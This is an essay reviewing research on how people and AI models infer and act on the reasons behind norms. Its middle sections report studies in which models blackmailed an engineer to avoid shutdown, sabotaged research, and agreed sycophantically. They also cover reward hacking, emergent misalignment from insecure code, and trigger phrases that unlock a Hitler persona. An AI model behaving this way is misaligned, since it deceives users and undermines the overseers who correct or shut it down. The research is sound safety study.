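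Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 online workers in the United States whether each of 25 people could cut to the front of a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. One customer needs to replace a dropped soup spoon, and another wants to buy a second soda. Others need to vomit, clean the bathroom or catch a flight that leaves in 20 minutes. Participants also estimated how the cutting would affect that person and the people waiting, and how things would go if everyone in the same situation did it.

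The answers ranged from general approval to general refusal, with every degree in between, so people weren't applying a flat rule against cutting, or a flat rule with one exception, such as that people may cut if they don't want the main thing the line is for. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which covers a larger collection of such cases, reports that 88 percent of 86 people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, while 5 percent would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front.

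Jin and colleagues explain such judgments partly by the rule's "function", by which they mean its purpose, so their term also covers rationales. The purpose of a line might be to distribute a service in an orderly way that gives everyone's claim the same weight. A customer who received the wrong order has already waited, so letting that customer return to the front serves this purpose. The explanation also works well for the dropped spoon, but not for the diabetic, who wants the same service as everyone else and hasn't waited for it. People seem to allow that exception because the need is urgent and the delay is short.

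Need can override a rule whatever the rule is for, so people can judge some violations acceptable without knowing the rule's purpose. In another set of cases, a stranger asked a man named Hank to damage a neighbor's property. When the stranger offered $100 to break all the neighbor's windows, 3 percent of 60 people thought it acceptable for Hank to do so. When the stranger threatened to shoot Hank's son unless Hank painted over a mural by the neighbor's daughter, 87 percent thought it acceptable to paint over the mural.

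So good judgment about exceptions is only weak evidence that people have worked out a particular norm's rationale. The study of lines also supports this conclusion. Of all the estimates that Awad and colleagues collected, the answer to "what if everyone in this situation did it?" correlated most strongly with whether people would allow the cutting. Philosophers call this test universalization. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) had found signs of it in cases such as a fisherman considering a more powerful hook. One such hook does no harm, but the fish would die out if everyone who wanted one used it. People objected more when more fishermen wanted the hook.

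A person can universalize without knowing why a group has its rule, as long as they know how the act would affect people and what those people care about. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because all the estimates of harm were correlated with each other and people may have answered the question about everyone by thinking of the harm in the case at hand. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tried to separate the harm if everyone acted from the harm in the case at hand. They used simulated agents who line up for water, and an observer has to imagine what would happen if all of them left the line. They propose that people sometimes use universalization alongside estimates of harm and benefit. Imagining such a world in full would be very complicated, because everyone is anticipating everyone else, and *How do People Universalize?*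 compares several shortcuts people might use.

Predicting these judgments does not show how people arrive at them. In a later summary of the work on waiting in line, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that a model that represents the circumstances, people's evaluations and the final verdict separately predicted 78.7 percent of answers correctly. A general-purpose machine-learning method without this structure was equally accurate.

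Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the reason for a rule. In the story, a summer camp moves its art tent beside the pool and forbids children to "cannonball" (jump in curled up, with a big splash). Half of the 149 participants read that the splashing had ruined the art, and the other half read that the noise had distracted the young artists. Everyone then judged 14 situations. In one, the artists are wearing headphones. In another, a cover shields their work from the water. In a third, a child wants to do a belly flop, which is loud but makes no splash.

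This design is very good for testing whether people use a rationale, because the rule stays the same and only the reason changes. In one case, a child is so small that she makes a big splash but never a loud noise. Only 32 percent of the people who had read about ruined art would let her jump, which fits the reason they had read. Comparing them with people who had read about noise and judged the same child would be decisive, but Jin and colleagues used the answers mainly to test language models. The best of those models, from 2022, did little better than guessing when asked whether an act fitted a rule's purpose, though current models are far more capable.

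The story in the pool experiment gave participants the reason, and a question then checked that they had understood it. The same is true of the experiments about dogs and shoes. These experiments therefore show what people do with a reason once they have one, but not whether they can infer one from observed behavior.

### Why people side with the text

People who know a rule's purpose may still have a good reason to follow its wording, such as needing to interpret it the same way as someone else. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports a survey in 15 countries that found a general tendency to follow a rule's letter over its spirit. The tendency varied a good deal between countries and was stronger among lawyers. In a further experiment, pairs of players interpreted rules without communicating, and they kept closer to the literal meaning when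 they had an incentive to give the same answer. Both players can see the words, but each would have to guess the other's view of the purpose.

Suppose the townspeople stay off their lawn to protect new seed. By early summer some of them think the grass is strong enough, and others don't. If each person decided separately whether the grass still needed protection, those who thought it did would argue with those who walked on it. They can avoid this if everyone, including people who are sure the grass would survive, keeps off until the town takes the sign down. People therefore have a reason to follow the rule without checking each time whether its purpose still applies.

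How strongly people favor a rule's text over its purpose depends on how researchers ask the question. In their last study, with 364 participants, Struchiner and colleagues sometimes asked only whether a person had broken the rule and sometimes also whether that person deserved moral blame. When they also asked about blame, participants gave breaches of the text an average of 4.6 on a seven-point scale and breaches of the purpose 3.5. When they didn't, both kinds of breach got about 3.5. People who can't express blame separately may include some of it in their answer about the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because Engelmann and colleagues never asked about blame and still found a large difference between text and purpose.

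Some people also follow rules simply because they are rules. In the baseline experiments in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), 55 to 70 percent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that was costly to follow, even though they were anonymous. The whole project involved 14,034 English speakers online.

This makes it harder for an observer to infer reasons from conduct. The visitor to the lawn assumed that if the seed were the reason, only 10 percent of walkers would still go around once the grass had grown. If people follow a rule's text in practice as often as Engelmann's participants did in their judgments, the figure would be about 65 percent. Seeing one person go around in summer would then lower the probability of the seed explanation from 33 percent to about 25 percent, rather than to 5 percent. The visitor also took a detour on the warden's day off as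 evidence that the ground was sacred, but a walker who respects rules as such might well go around too, and the visitor's list of explanations left out that possibility. Contrast cases still help, but each provides less evidence when people follow a rule beyond the point where its reason applies.

An AI system that had learned the right reason for a norm could also go wrong by acting on that reason too readily. For example, it might cross the lawn in June because it correctly judged that the grass would withstand it, and the neighbors would be right to object.

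### What human learners already have

Participants in the restaurant study gave the guide dog and the quiet dog nearly the same ratings for being a dog and for bothering customers. Yet 90 percent said the quiet dog broke the rule, while only 48 percent said the guide dog did. Neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose explains this 42-point difference. Participants presumably knew that blind people depend on guide dogs and that restaurants usually admit them. The story did not include this information, and a system that had learned only from the owner's past conduct toward dogs would lack it.

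People have much of this knowledge before they meet a new norm. They get hungry, tired and embarrassed, so they can guess what a rule about food or noise might be for by thinking about what would bother them. In *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues found evidence in four studies that people use the same criteria to attribute purposes to rules as to physical objects. Inferring an object's purpose also takes background knowledge. Someone who had never seen a corked bottle would have trouble saying what a corkscrew is for, however carefully they examined it. People also can't always infer the reasons for another society's norms from needs they share with its members. Knowing what hunger and tiredness feel like, for example, doesn't help anyone guess why an Awá arrow needs dark feathers.

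Children also get explanations. The 2016 paper on single actions notes that children typically learn norms from adult instruction, but finds that they can learn an invented norm about a simple action without it. Teaching still makes a difference. Butler and colleagues (2015) showed three-year-olds how to use an unfamiliar object, sometimes teaching them and sometimes just letting them see. The children protested in both cases when other people used it differently, but those who had been taught kept protesting for longer as more people ignored the norm. In ordinary life, the teaching often includes the reason. A parent who says "Shh, the baby's asleep" gives the child a rule, the reason for it and a hint about when it will stop applying.

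Children also get corrections, which matter most in new cases. A child who has understood that quiet is for the baby may start shouting in the library, where there is no baby, and an adult will explain that people are reading. After enough of these exchanges, the child has a good grasp of when and why to be quiet, gained by acting on possible reasons and being corrected rather than by observation. The adults may be wrong about why they keep a norm, but they can usually tell the child which conduct the group will accept.

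To test the argument properly, researchers would show adults silent recordings from a society they knew nothing about, with no explanations and no chance to ask questions or try things out, and then ask them why its members follow a certain norm. The researchers would compare the answers with the reasons that members recognize, and with members' verdicts on cases that the recordings didn't include. NormGym came close to the first half of this test, and its best human players did well, but its norms had no underlying reasons to infer. Harris's observer at the school gate was in roughly the right position. Even with the advantage of a human's experience of having feet, that observer could still have concluded that the children preferred one shoe.

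## Do the reasons given in training change what a language model does in new cases?

A parent tells a child, "Shh, the baby's asleep." To measure what the reason adds, a researcher would need an identical child who hears only "Shh". Both children would keep quiet during the nap, so any difference would appear only once the baby woke up. Developers can get close to this experiment with language models by training copies of one model on the same conduct, varying the reason given for it, and comparing the copies in cases left out of training.

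### The coin at the end of the level

Game-playing agents show what can happen when training contains no reasons. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The scoring was correct, since only the coin earned points. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

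This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, hit it by chance in 55.5 percent.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped, just as the visitor learned nothing about the lawn from more ordinary detours. The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues added contrast cases, placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin scattered over just the rightmost fifth of each level also went for coins everywhere else.

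In another game, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training levels fit either goal. Designers could influence these agents only through the score and the choice of levels, but a language model can also read an explanation.

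### Declining with and without an explanation

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4, sometimes acted seriously unethically in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out. In tests where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so 22 percent of the time on average.

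They first tried training on demonstrations alone. They generated scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent, a small gain from so many examples so similar to the tests. Selecting transcripts by a preference model's score worked even worse, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

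Next, they generated responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They again kept only transcripts in which the AI declined, and they deleted the instruction before training. In these responses the AI more often discussed its ethics and values openly, and training on the best set lowered misconduct to about 3 percent.

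In the third dataset, the roles were reversed, and the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing quick action only where engineers can easily reverse it. The table gives the results, with sizes in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

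| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AI declines to misbehave (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| AI declines and reasons about ethics (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19% |

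Training on the advice matched the best result from the larger dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though none of it involved an AI facing a temptation of its own. The model trained on the advice also did best in a broader automated check for misconduct, so it had probably learned more than how to recognize the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model the desired behavior isn't enough and that it must learn why the behavior makes sense. Their comparison supports this but doesn't show that the reasons made the difference, because the better transcripts, which were produced with an extra instruction, differ from the others in more than their reasons. The others also contain reasons. In one, an AI that inspects damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In a transcript produced with the instruction, an AI refuses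 to falsify performance data, and also plans to record the problem, object to the unfair criteria and use the proper channels. A model could learn more from the second transcript just because the AI in it does more things right.

The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, since a comparison with 8,000 in each set gave similar results, but their quality might. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude reread each response beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent. The unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and it is hard to advise someone on a dilemma without giving any reasons, so missing reasons probably don't explain the gap between 19 and 1 percent. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

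A cleaner experiment would keep the wording of every action the same and change only the explanation. One copy of the model would train on relevant explanations, and another on irrelevant ones of equal length and fluency. If only the first copy improved, the improvement would be due to the reasons.

All these reasons also came from the developer, Anthropic, which wrote the constitution that Claude applied to thousands of cases. Nobody inferred a reason from observed behavior, so the experiment resembles hearing the parent's whole sentence rather than watching the silent recordings of an unknown society.

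### Reasons in documents

Developers can also teach reasons through text other than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented articles about the constitution and on stories whose narrator explains why an AI character behaves well. Training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

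OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, reported much less success. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well and the text explains why they avoided the alternative. It trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents. After training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, however, they scored about the same on average in realistic tasks, and the copy trained on bad behavior sometimes did better.

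The two results are compatible, because the documents differed and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. But together they make it hard to claim that a model will act on a reason just because it has read the reason many times. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a related gap in their own models, which answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Similarly, Hart's observer at the traffic light could have reported the drivers' rule correctly without accepting it.

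### The same code for a different purpose

In Anthropic's experiments, the responses changed along with the reasons, whereas in a control from a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, only the reasons changed. The study trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

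For the control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. They suggested that a teacher's request explains the code without ill will, whereas flaws that nobody asked for suggest an assistant that wants to harm the user. A helpful assistant is likely to write insecure code for a teacher who requests it but very unlikely to give it to an unsuspecting user, so only the original dataset is evidence of malice.

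This control comes closer than *Teaching Claude Why* to holding behavior fixed, but only the text stays the same. One assistant does what the user asked and the other deceives the user, so the acts differ, as they did when Pike's two speakers in parliament used identical words. The control shows that the purpose of an act can affect what a model learns from training. It doesn't show what happens when two groups do the same thing, on request or not, and justify it differently.

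Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast when they trained models on advice about health, careers and cars. Models trained on answers written in an "evil" character showed far more misconduct elsewhere than models trained on answers that were merely wrong, which showed almost none. The two sets of answers differed in content as well as in apparent motive, so this is weaker evidence than the control, but it supports the same conclusion.

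The control is also less clear-cut than it first seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the models gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were bad when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. Asked about gender roles in that setting, one answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. If the models had learned only that insecure code is acceptable when a teacher needs it, mentioning a class should not have led them to insult women. They seem instead to have associated some general misconduct with classrooms. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect, at 0.3 percent.

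With other models, saying that the insecure code is for teaching only partly prevents misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which training on the teaching version caused more misconduct than no training, but less than training on the original insecure code. In the paper's own measurements, neither version was clearly worse than the other.

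### Accounting for bad behavior in advance

Developers have since turned the same idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. In the training data, they instruct the model to show the unwanted behavior, and they remove that instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English, but still often in capitals.

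Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to inoculate models trained on insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, but almost never misbehaved on other subjects. The instruction gives about the worst motive an assistant could have, so the protection can't depend on the reason being a good one. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. *Teaching Claude Why* reports what may be the same effect in reverse. Training on highly ethical responses reduced misconduct more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them.

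The instruction's content matters. An instruction that described code with subtle errors protected the model, but a very similar one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that instructions describing the bad trait worked better than placebo instructions. In three models with different earlier training, a strong instruction reduced broad misconduct from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less.

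Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried instructions that give a more innocent reason for the behavior. One of their datasets is ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun. In each example, a user proposes a solution to an arithmetic problem, and the model praises the user, confirms the solution and works through it. The user is always right, so the examples fit both "agree when the user is right" and "always agree". Ordinary training on them produced a model that also confirmed wrong solutions. Adding a statement that the user is correct usually reduced this, as one would expect if the statement explained the agreement.

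However, the effect was fragile. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", though few people would see any difference in the reason. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the test to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely gave users a genuine correction, so a model can stop agreeing without having learned that agreement depends on the facts.

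Some of these successes also have a simpler explanation. Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can confine a behavior to contexts that contain that prompt. A model that learns to write Spanish only after a certain string of words will write English without that string, whatever the words mean. Rephrasing the instruction across examples reduces this effect. The placebo comparisons show that the prompt's meaning has some effect too, but a drop in misconduct doesn't by itself show that the model learned a reason.

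In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave Hitler as their name without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Many also did so after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which uses most of the same words but means the opposite.

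This happened less when a model learned from its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own output didn't give bad answers under innocent instructions or ones that meant the opposite of the training instruction. Under the exact training instruction, it still gave bad answers 11.6 percent of the time, about half the rate of a copy trained on another model's output.

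*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a belief acquired earlier could account for bad behavior, as a prompt can, in a setting where a model earns rewards by cheating on tasks. An inoculation prompt kept the cheating from spreading into other misconduct. Documents meant to give the model a protective belief did not prevent this spread, even though the model's behavior suggested that it had acquired the belief. Documents did influence later learning when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. So a model may be able to report a reason without using it to interpret its own training.

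### Identical lessons, different pupils

When the prompts and documents work, they work by drawing on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues showed this by training a model to speak Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob". After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though a matching experiment with capital letters and "You are Alice" worked less well.

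Earlier training can even reverse the effect of later training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took versions of an open model saved at different points in its initial training on general text. They then trained each version on the same insecure code, and no version received a reason that the others lacked. Some versions became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly safer.

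The amount of training alone does not explain which versions were safer. In another comparison, Wen and colleagues gave two versions the same further training, which included 1,000 examples of safe behavior. They then tested both with an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The version trained on 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53 percent of the time, while the version trained on 4.9 trillion resisted only 21 percent of the time.

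Models from different developers also vary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment from training on insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models. Models that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more. Perhaps they had more room to get worse, or perhaps unrequested flaws are stronger evidence of a change of character in an assistant that was previously honest.

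Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain how far a trained behavior spreads. They trained 120 models, each under one of 15 instructions, to do things like mention goblins or agree with users' mistakes, then tested them under the other instructions. A behavior spread further if its training instruction put the model in a state close to its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no other instructions.

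Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. In one test, researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default, then used that instruction while teaching the model to agree with users. They compared this with a model that had the same agreement training but not the first step. Without the first step, the model agreed with users' wrong answers 26 percentage points more often under the playful instruction than under others. With it, the gap was under 6 points, so the habit had spread almost fully to the other instructions.

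Generalization can still be predictable across models with different earlier training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The relationship between the rate on the trained subject and the rate on a new subject was nearly the same across models. The models differed more in how readily they picked up the behavior than in how far it then spread. A notable exception was a smaller model from the OLMo-3 family that Wen and colleagues studied, so the reversals they found may be more extreme than other models would show.

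### A developer's reasons and a village's

A short explanation can do what many demonstrations cannot, so someone who wanted a model to follow the fishing village's norms could usefully include the villagers' talk of their ancestors in its training data, along with the record of boats staying ashore. But nothing so far shows that the model would then extend the norm to new cases as the villagers' reason requires.

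*Teaching Claude Why* could not have shown whether the particular reasons given in training change what a model does in new cases. Its tests measure only whether the model misbehaves, and almost any decent reason rules out blackmail. A model would pass whether it declined out of respect for people's privacy or because blackmail is illegal. These reasons would lead to different behavior only in a case where one applies and the other doesn't, such as a legal but cruel use of private information.

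For the lagoon, the test would train two copies of a model on the same record of the villagers' conduct. One copy would also read that the month belongs to the ancestors, and the other that the closure protects spawning fish. Both would then be told that the fish had begun to spawn six weeks earlier than before. If the reasons affected what the copies did, the first would keep the old month and the second would move the closure. A third copy, trained on the record without any reason, would show what the model would do anyway. Given what Wen and colleagues found, this copy matters because a model that has read a great deal about conservation might move the closure unprompted, and its developers could mistake this for something it had learned from the village.

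Training a model on a wrong reason could do more damage than giving it no reason. The observer who thought that Harris's children liked going barefoot could have written thousands of explanations saying so. A model trained on them would do what the children did at the school gate, but if the explanations worked as well as Anthropic's did, it would wrongly withhold the second pair of shoes. The observer would have had to check the explanations with the children, whereas Anthropic could check each response against a constitution it had written itself.

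## Can people state the reasons for their norms?

Harris asked children why they came to school in one shoe and learned the reason. An AI system could also ask people for their reasons, which would avoid much of the guesswork of inferring them from behavior. But people may not know why they follow a norm, may not want to say, or may make up a reason on the spot and believe it.

### How researchers ask

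Ethnographers rarely rely only on asking people why they hold a norm. The anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied food taboos on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where women avoid certain sea animals while pregnant or breastfeeding. According to their *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010), Fijian women interviewed each mother in private and asked her to list the foods she avoided in pregnancy before going through a checklist of 17 foods.

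A checklist can err by suggesting answers, while people making a list get tired and forget things. Between 56 and 74 percent of the women listed each of the most widely avoided foods unprompted, compared with at least 87 percent on the checklist. The lists also included foods missing from the checklist, such as red snapper and two local categories, "poison fish" and "sliced fish" (fish so big that people cut them up with the long knives they use for farming).

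Some questions didn't ask for reasons or rules. The team showed 55 adults the names of three creatures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From many such answers, the team worked out that people group the moray eel with the freshwater eel, without anyone having to state that grouping.

People found questions about others' feelings harder to answer. In earlier interviews, when asked how neighbors would feel about someone who had broken a norm, people usually said what the neighbors would do, and many were reluctant to guess at feelings. They answered readily once they could choose from a list (angry, ashamed, indifferent and so on), but the researchers had written the list.

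A question can also contain an assumption that makes no sense locally. Another study asked Yasawans to judge a theft between people who didn't know each other. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* objects that nearly all Yasawans know each other, so the story could hardly have been about them.

Bicchieri's way of measuring norms avoids some of these problems by asking about expectations. Researchers ask people what they do, what they think one should do, what they expect others to do, and what they expect others to think one should do. They can check answers to the last two questions against what the others said, and pay people for accuracy. They can then change the expectations and see whether behavior changes. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao, people divided money with a stranger after learning what earlier participants had done or had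 thought right. When the two conflicted, people's choices followed what they expected others to do.

This procedure shows whether a norm exists and what sustains it, but not the rationale for it. Researchers could extend the method by paying people to guess which reason most of their neighbors would give. If the guesses agreed and were correct, the group would have a shared rationale, regardless of why each person complied.

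Language models have an advantage in learning the reasons people state over a system that sees only behavior, such as people walking around a lawn, because they are trained on sermons, court judgments, advice columns and many arguments about how to behave. But people who write about a norm often don't follow it themselves. The Yasawan dialect is unwritten, for example, so a model has probably learned about the fish taboos mainly from researchers. It may be better at explaining the toxins than at repeating what a grandmother tells her granddaughter.

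### Explanations people make up

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their own behavior. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

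In another study, students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of a given category that came to mind. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because they liked the box.

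Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to outsiders and asked what would influence people in that situation. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports about themselves. If the participants had been relying on introspection, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses. The participants seem instead to have applied a common theory of why people do things, as an observer would.

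These experiments used causes that hardly anyone would think of, so they can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task, and that errors come from asking them to explain it afterward.

The findings also concern people's own motives, not their group's rationale for a norm. A walker who says "we keep off because the ground is sacred" may be wrong about why she keeps off, if the fine alone would have been enough. But she can still be right that her town justifies the norm this way.

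Moral dumbfounding threatens rationales more directly, because it suggests that people may hold a norm firmly without having any reason for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told 30 students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Only 20 percent of the students said this was all right. The others gave reasons, such as the risk of a deformed child, and an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then said they still knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

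Critics reply that the students had reasons and that the interviewer was wrong to dismiss those reasons. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson pointed out in 2012 that a risky act is still risky even if it turns out well. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people didn't believe such an act would be harmless, while others thought that breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. Once the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either of these reasons, almost nobody was dumbfounded.

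Cillian McHugh and colleagues answered in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a person's judgment is based on it. They excluded people who agreed with a reason only if those people had also mentioned it themselves and, in later studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Few people met that standard when the reason was harm, and some of the rest admitted to having no reason. This standard seems right to me, and it is also practical for an AI system, which should trust a stated reason more if the person's judgments of other cases follow it.

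In choice blindness, people fail to notice that their answer has been changed, and may defend the changed answer as their own. In a 2012 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people in Sweden rated their agreement with 12 moral statements, such as that the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned the page, a patch of paper came off and left two statements reversed, so their ratings now expressed the opposite opinion. The researchers then asked them to read out some answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

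Some speakers may have noticed and been too polite to say so. But an interviewer who heard only the explanations would have recorded a fluent rationale for a view the speaker had just rejected. An AI system that asks leading questions could prompt people to make up the reasons it then reports.

### When an invented reason is useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that people make up reasons after the fact, but argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that doing so can be sensible. Instincts, habits and norms often contain useful information that nobody has stated. People can turn some of it into beliefs and desires to reason with later by asking what they would have to believe and want for their behavior to make sense. Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), with the person's own behavior as the data.

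For example, a cook who adds ash to maize out of tradition might decide that the ash must make the maize healthier. She would be right, although that was not why she added it, and this belief may lead her to look for a substitute when the ash runs out.

If Cushman is right, people who interpret themselves this way face the same ambiguities as IRL, so the reasons they invent can be wrong even when they are useful. The cook could just as easily have decided that the ash improves the taste, and then left it out for guests who prefer plain maize.

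Once people have adopted a reason, though, it can become a real one. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues used the reversal trick on political opinions and measured the same opinions again a week later. Participants' views had moved toward the false answers, and had moved considerably further if the researchers had asked them for supporting arguments. So a reason that misstates how someone came to hold a view may still be a good guide to what they will do next. Asking for reasons can also change what is being measured, since a person may leave the interview with a rationale they didn't have before.

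### The calves of Kerala

In his 1979 book on cultural materialism, Harris described asking farmers in the south Indian state of Kerala about their cattle. They told him that they would never deliberately shorten a calf's life, by slaughter or starvation, and that every calf had a right to live, whatever its sex. But male calves died almost twice as often as females, and among cattle under a year old there were 67 males for every 100 females.

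The farmers in Kerala knew that more male calves died than female, and said that the males were weaker and got sick more often. When Harris asked why, several said that the males ate less. One or two added that this was because the males were allowed only a few seconds at their mothers' teats. No farmer went on to give Harris's own explanation, which was that farmers in Kerala had little use for oxen, and so raised the females and let the males go hungry.

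A comparison between regions supports this explanation well. If male calves were naturally weaker, more males than females should die everywhere. But in parts of India where farmers need oxen for plowing, the imbalance is reversed, and some states had more than 200 oxen for every 100 cows.

*Cultural Materialism*, by Buzney and Marcoux, describes Harris's broader claim that scarce feed and the need for draft animals shaped Hindu beliefs about cattle. This claim is harder to establish than the difference in the calves' deaths, and critics have thought that Harris relied too heavily on material conditions. But the difference in deaths alone is enough to show that the farmers' account of their conduct was incomplete.

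The farmers weren't necessarily lying. Each farmer may have attended to one sickly calf at a time and never added up the deaths, or some may have understood but not wanted to tell a foreign professor. Their answers to the follow-up questions came closer to the cause than their first answer did, so a patient interviewer might have learned more.

Suppose a farmer in Kerala buys an automatic feeder that learns from past practice. It would give the female calves more milk, because that is what the family has always done. A feeder that learned from interviews would treat all the calves alike, and the household might run short of milk to drink or sell. The farmer could be unhappy with either machine, but only the second follows a rule he would be willing to defend. The first would turn a preference he may never have admitted to himself into a deliberate policy. The designer should at least show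 him the numbers before choosing for him.

### The fish that pregnant women avoid

The reasons Fijian women give are closer to the function, though far from identical to it. Tropical reef fish can carry ciguatera toxins. These come from a microscopic organism that lives among algae, and they become more concentrated up the food chain. Poisoning causes vomiting, joint pain, and a burning sensation from cold water. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) report that 58 percent of a random sample of 60 adults on Yasawa had been poisoned at least once.

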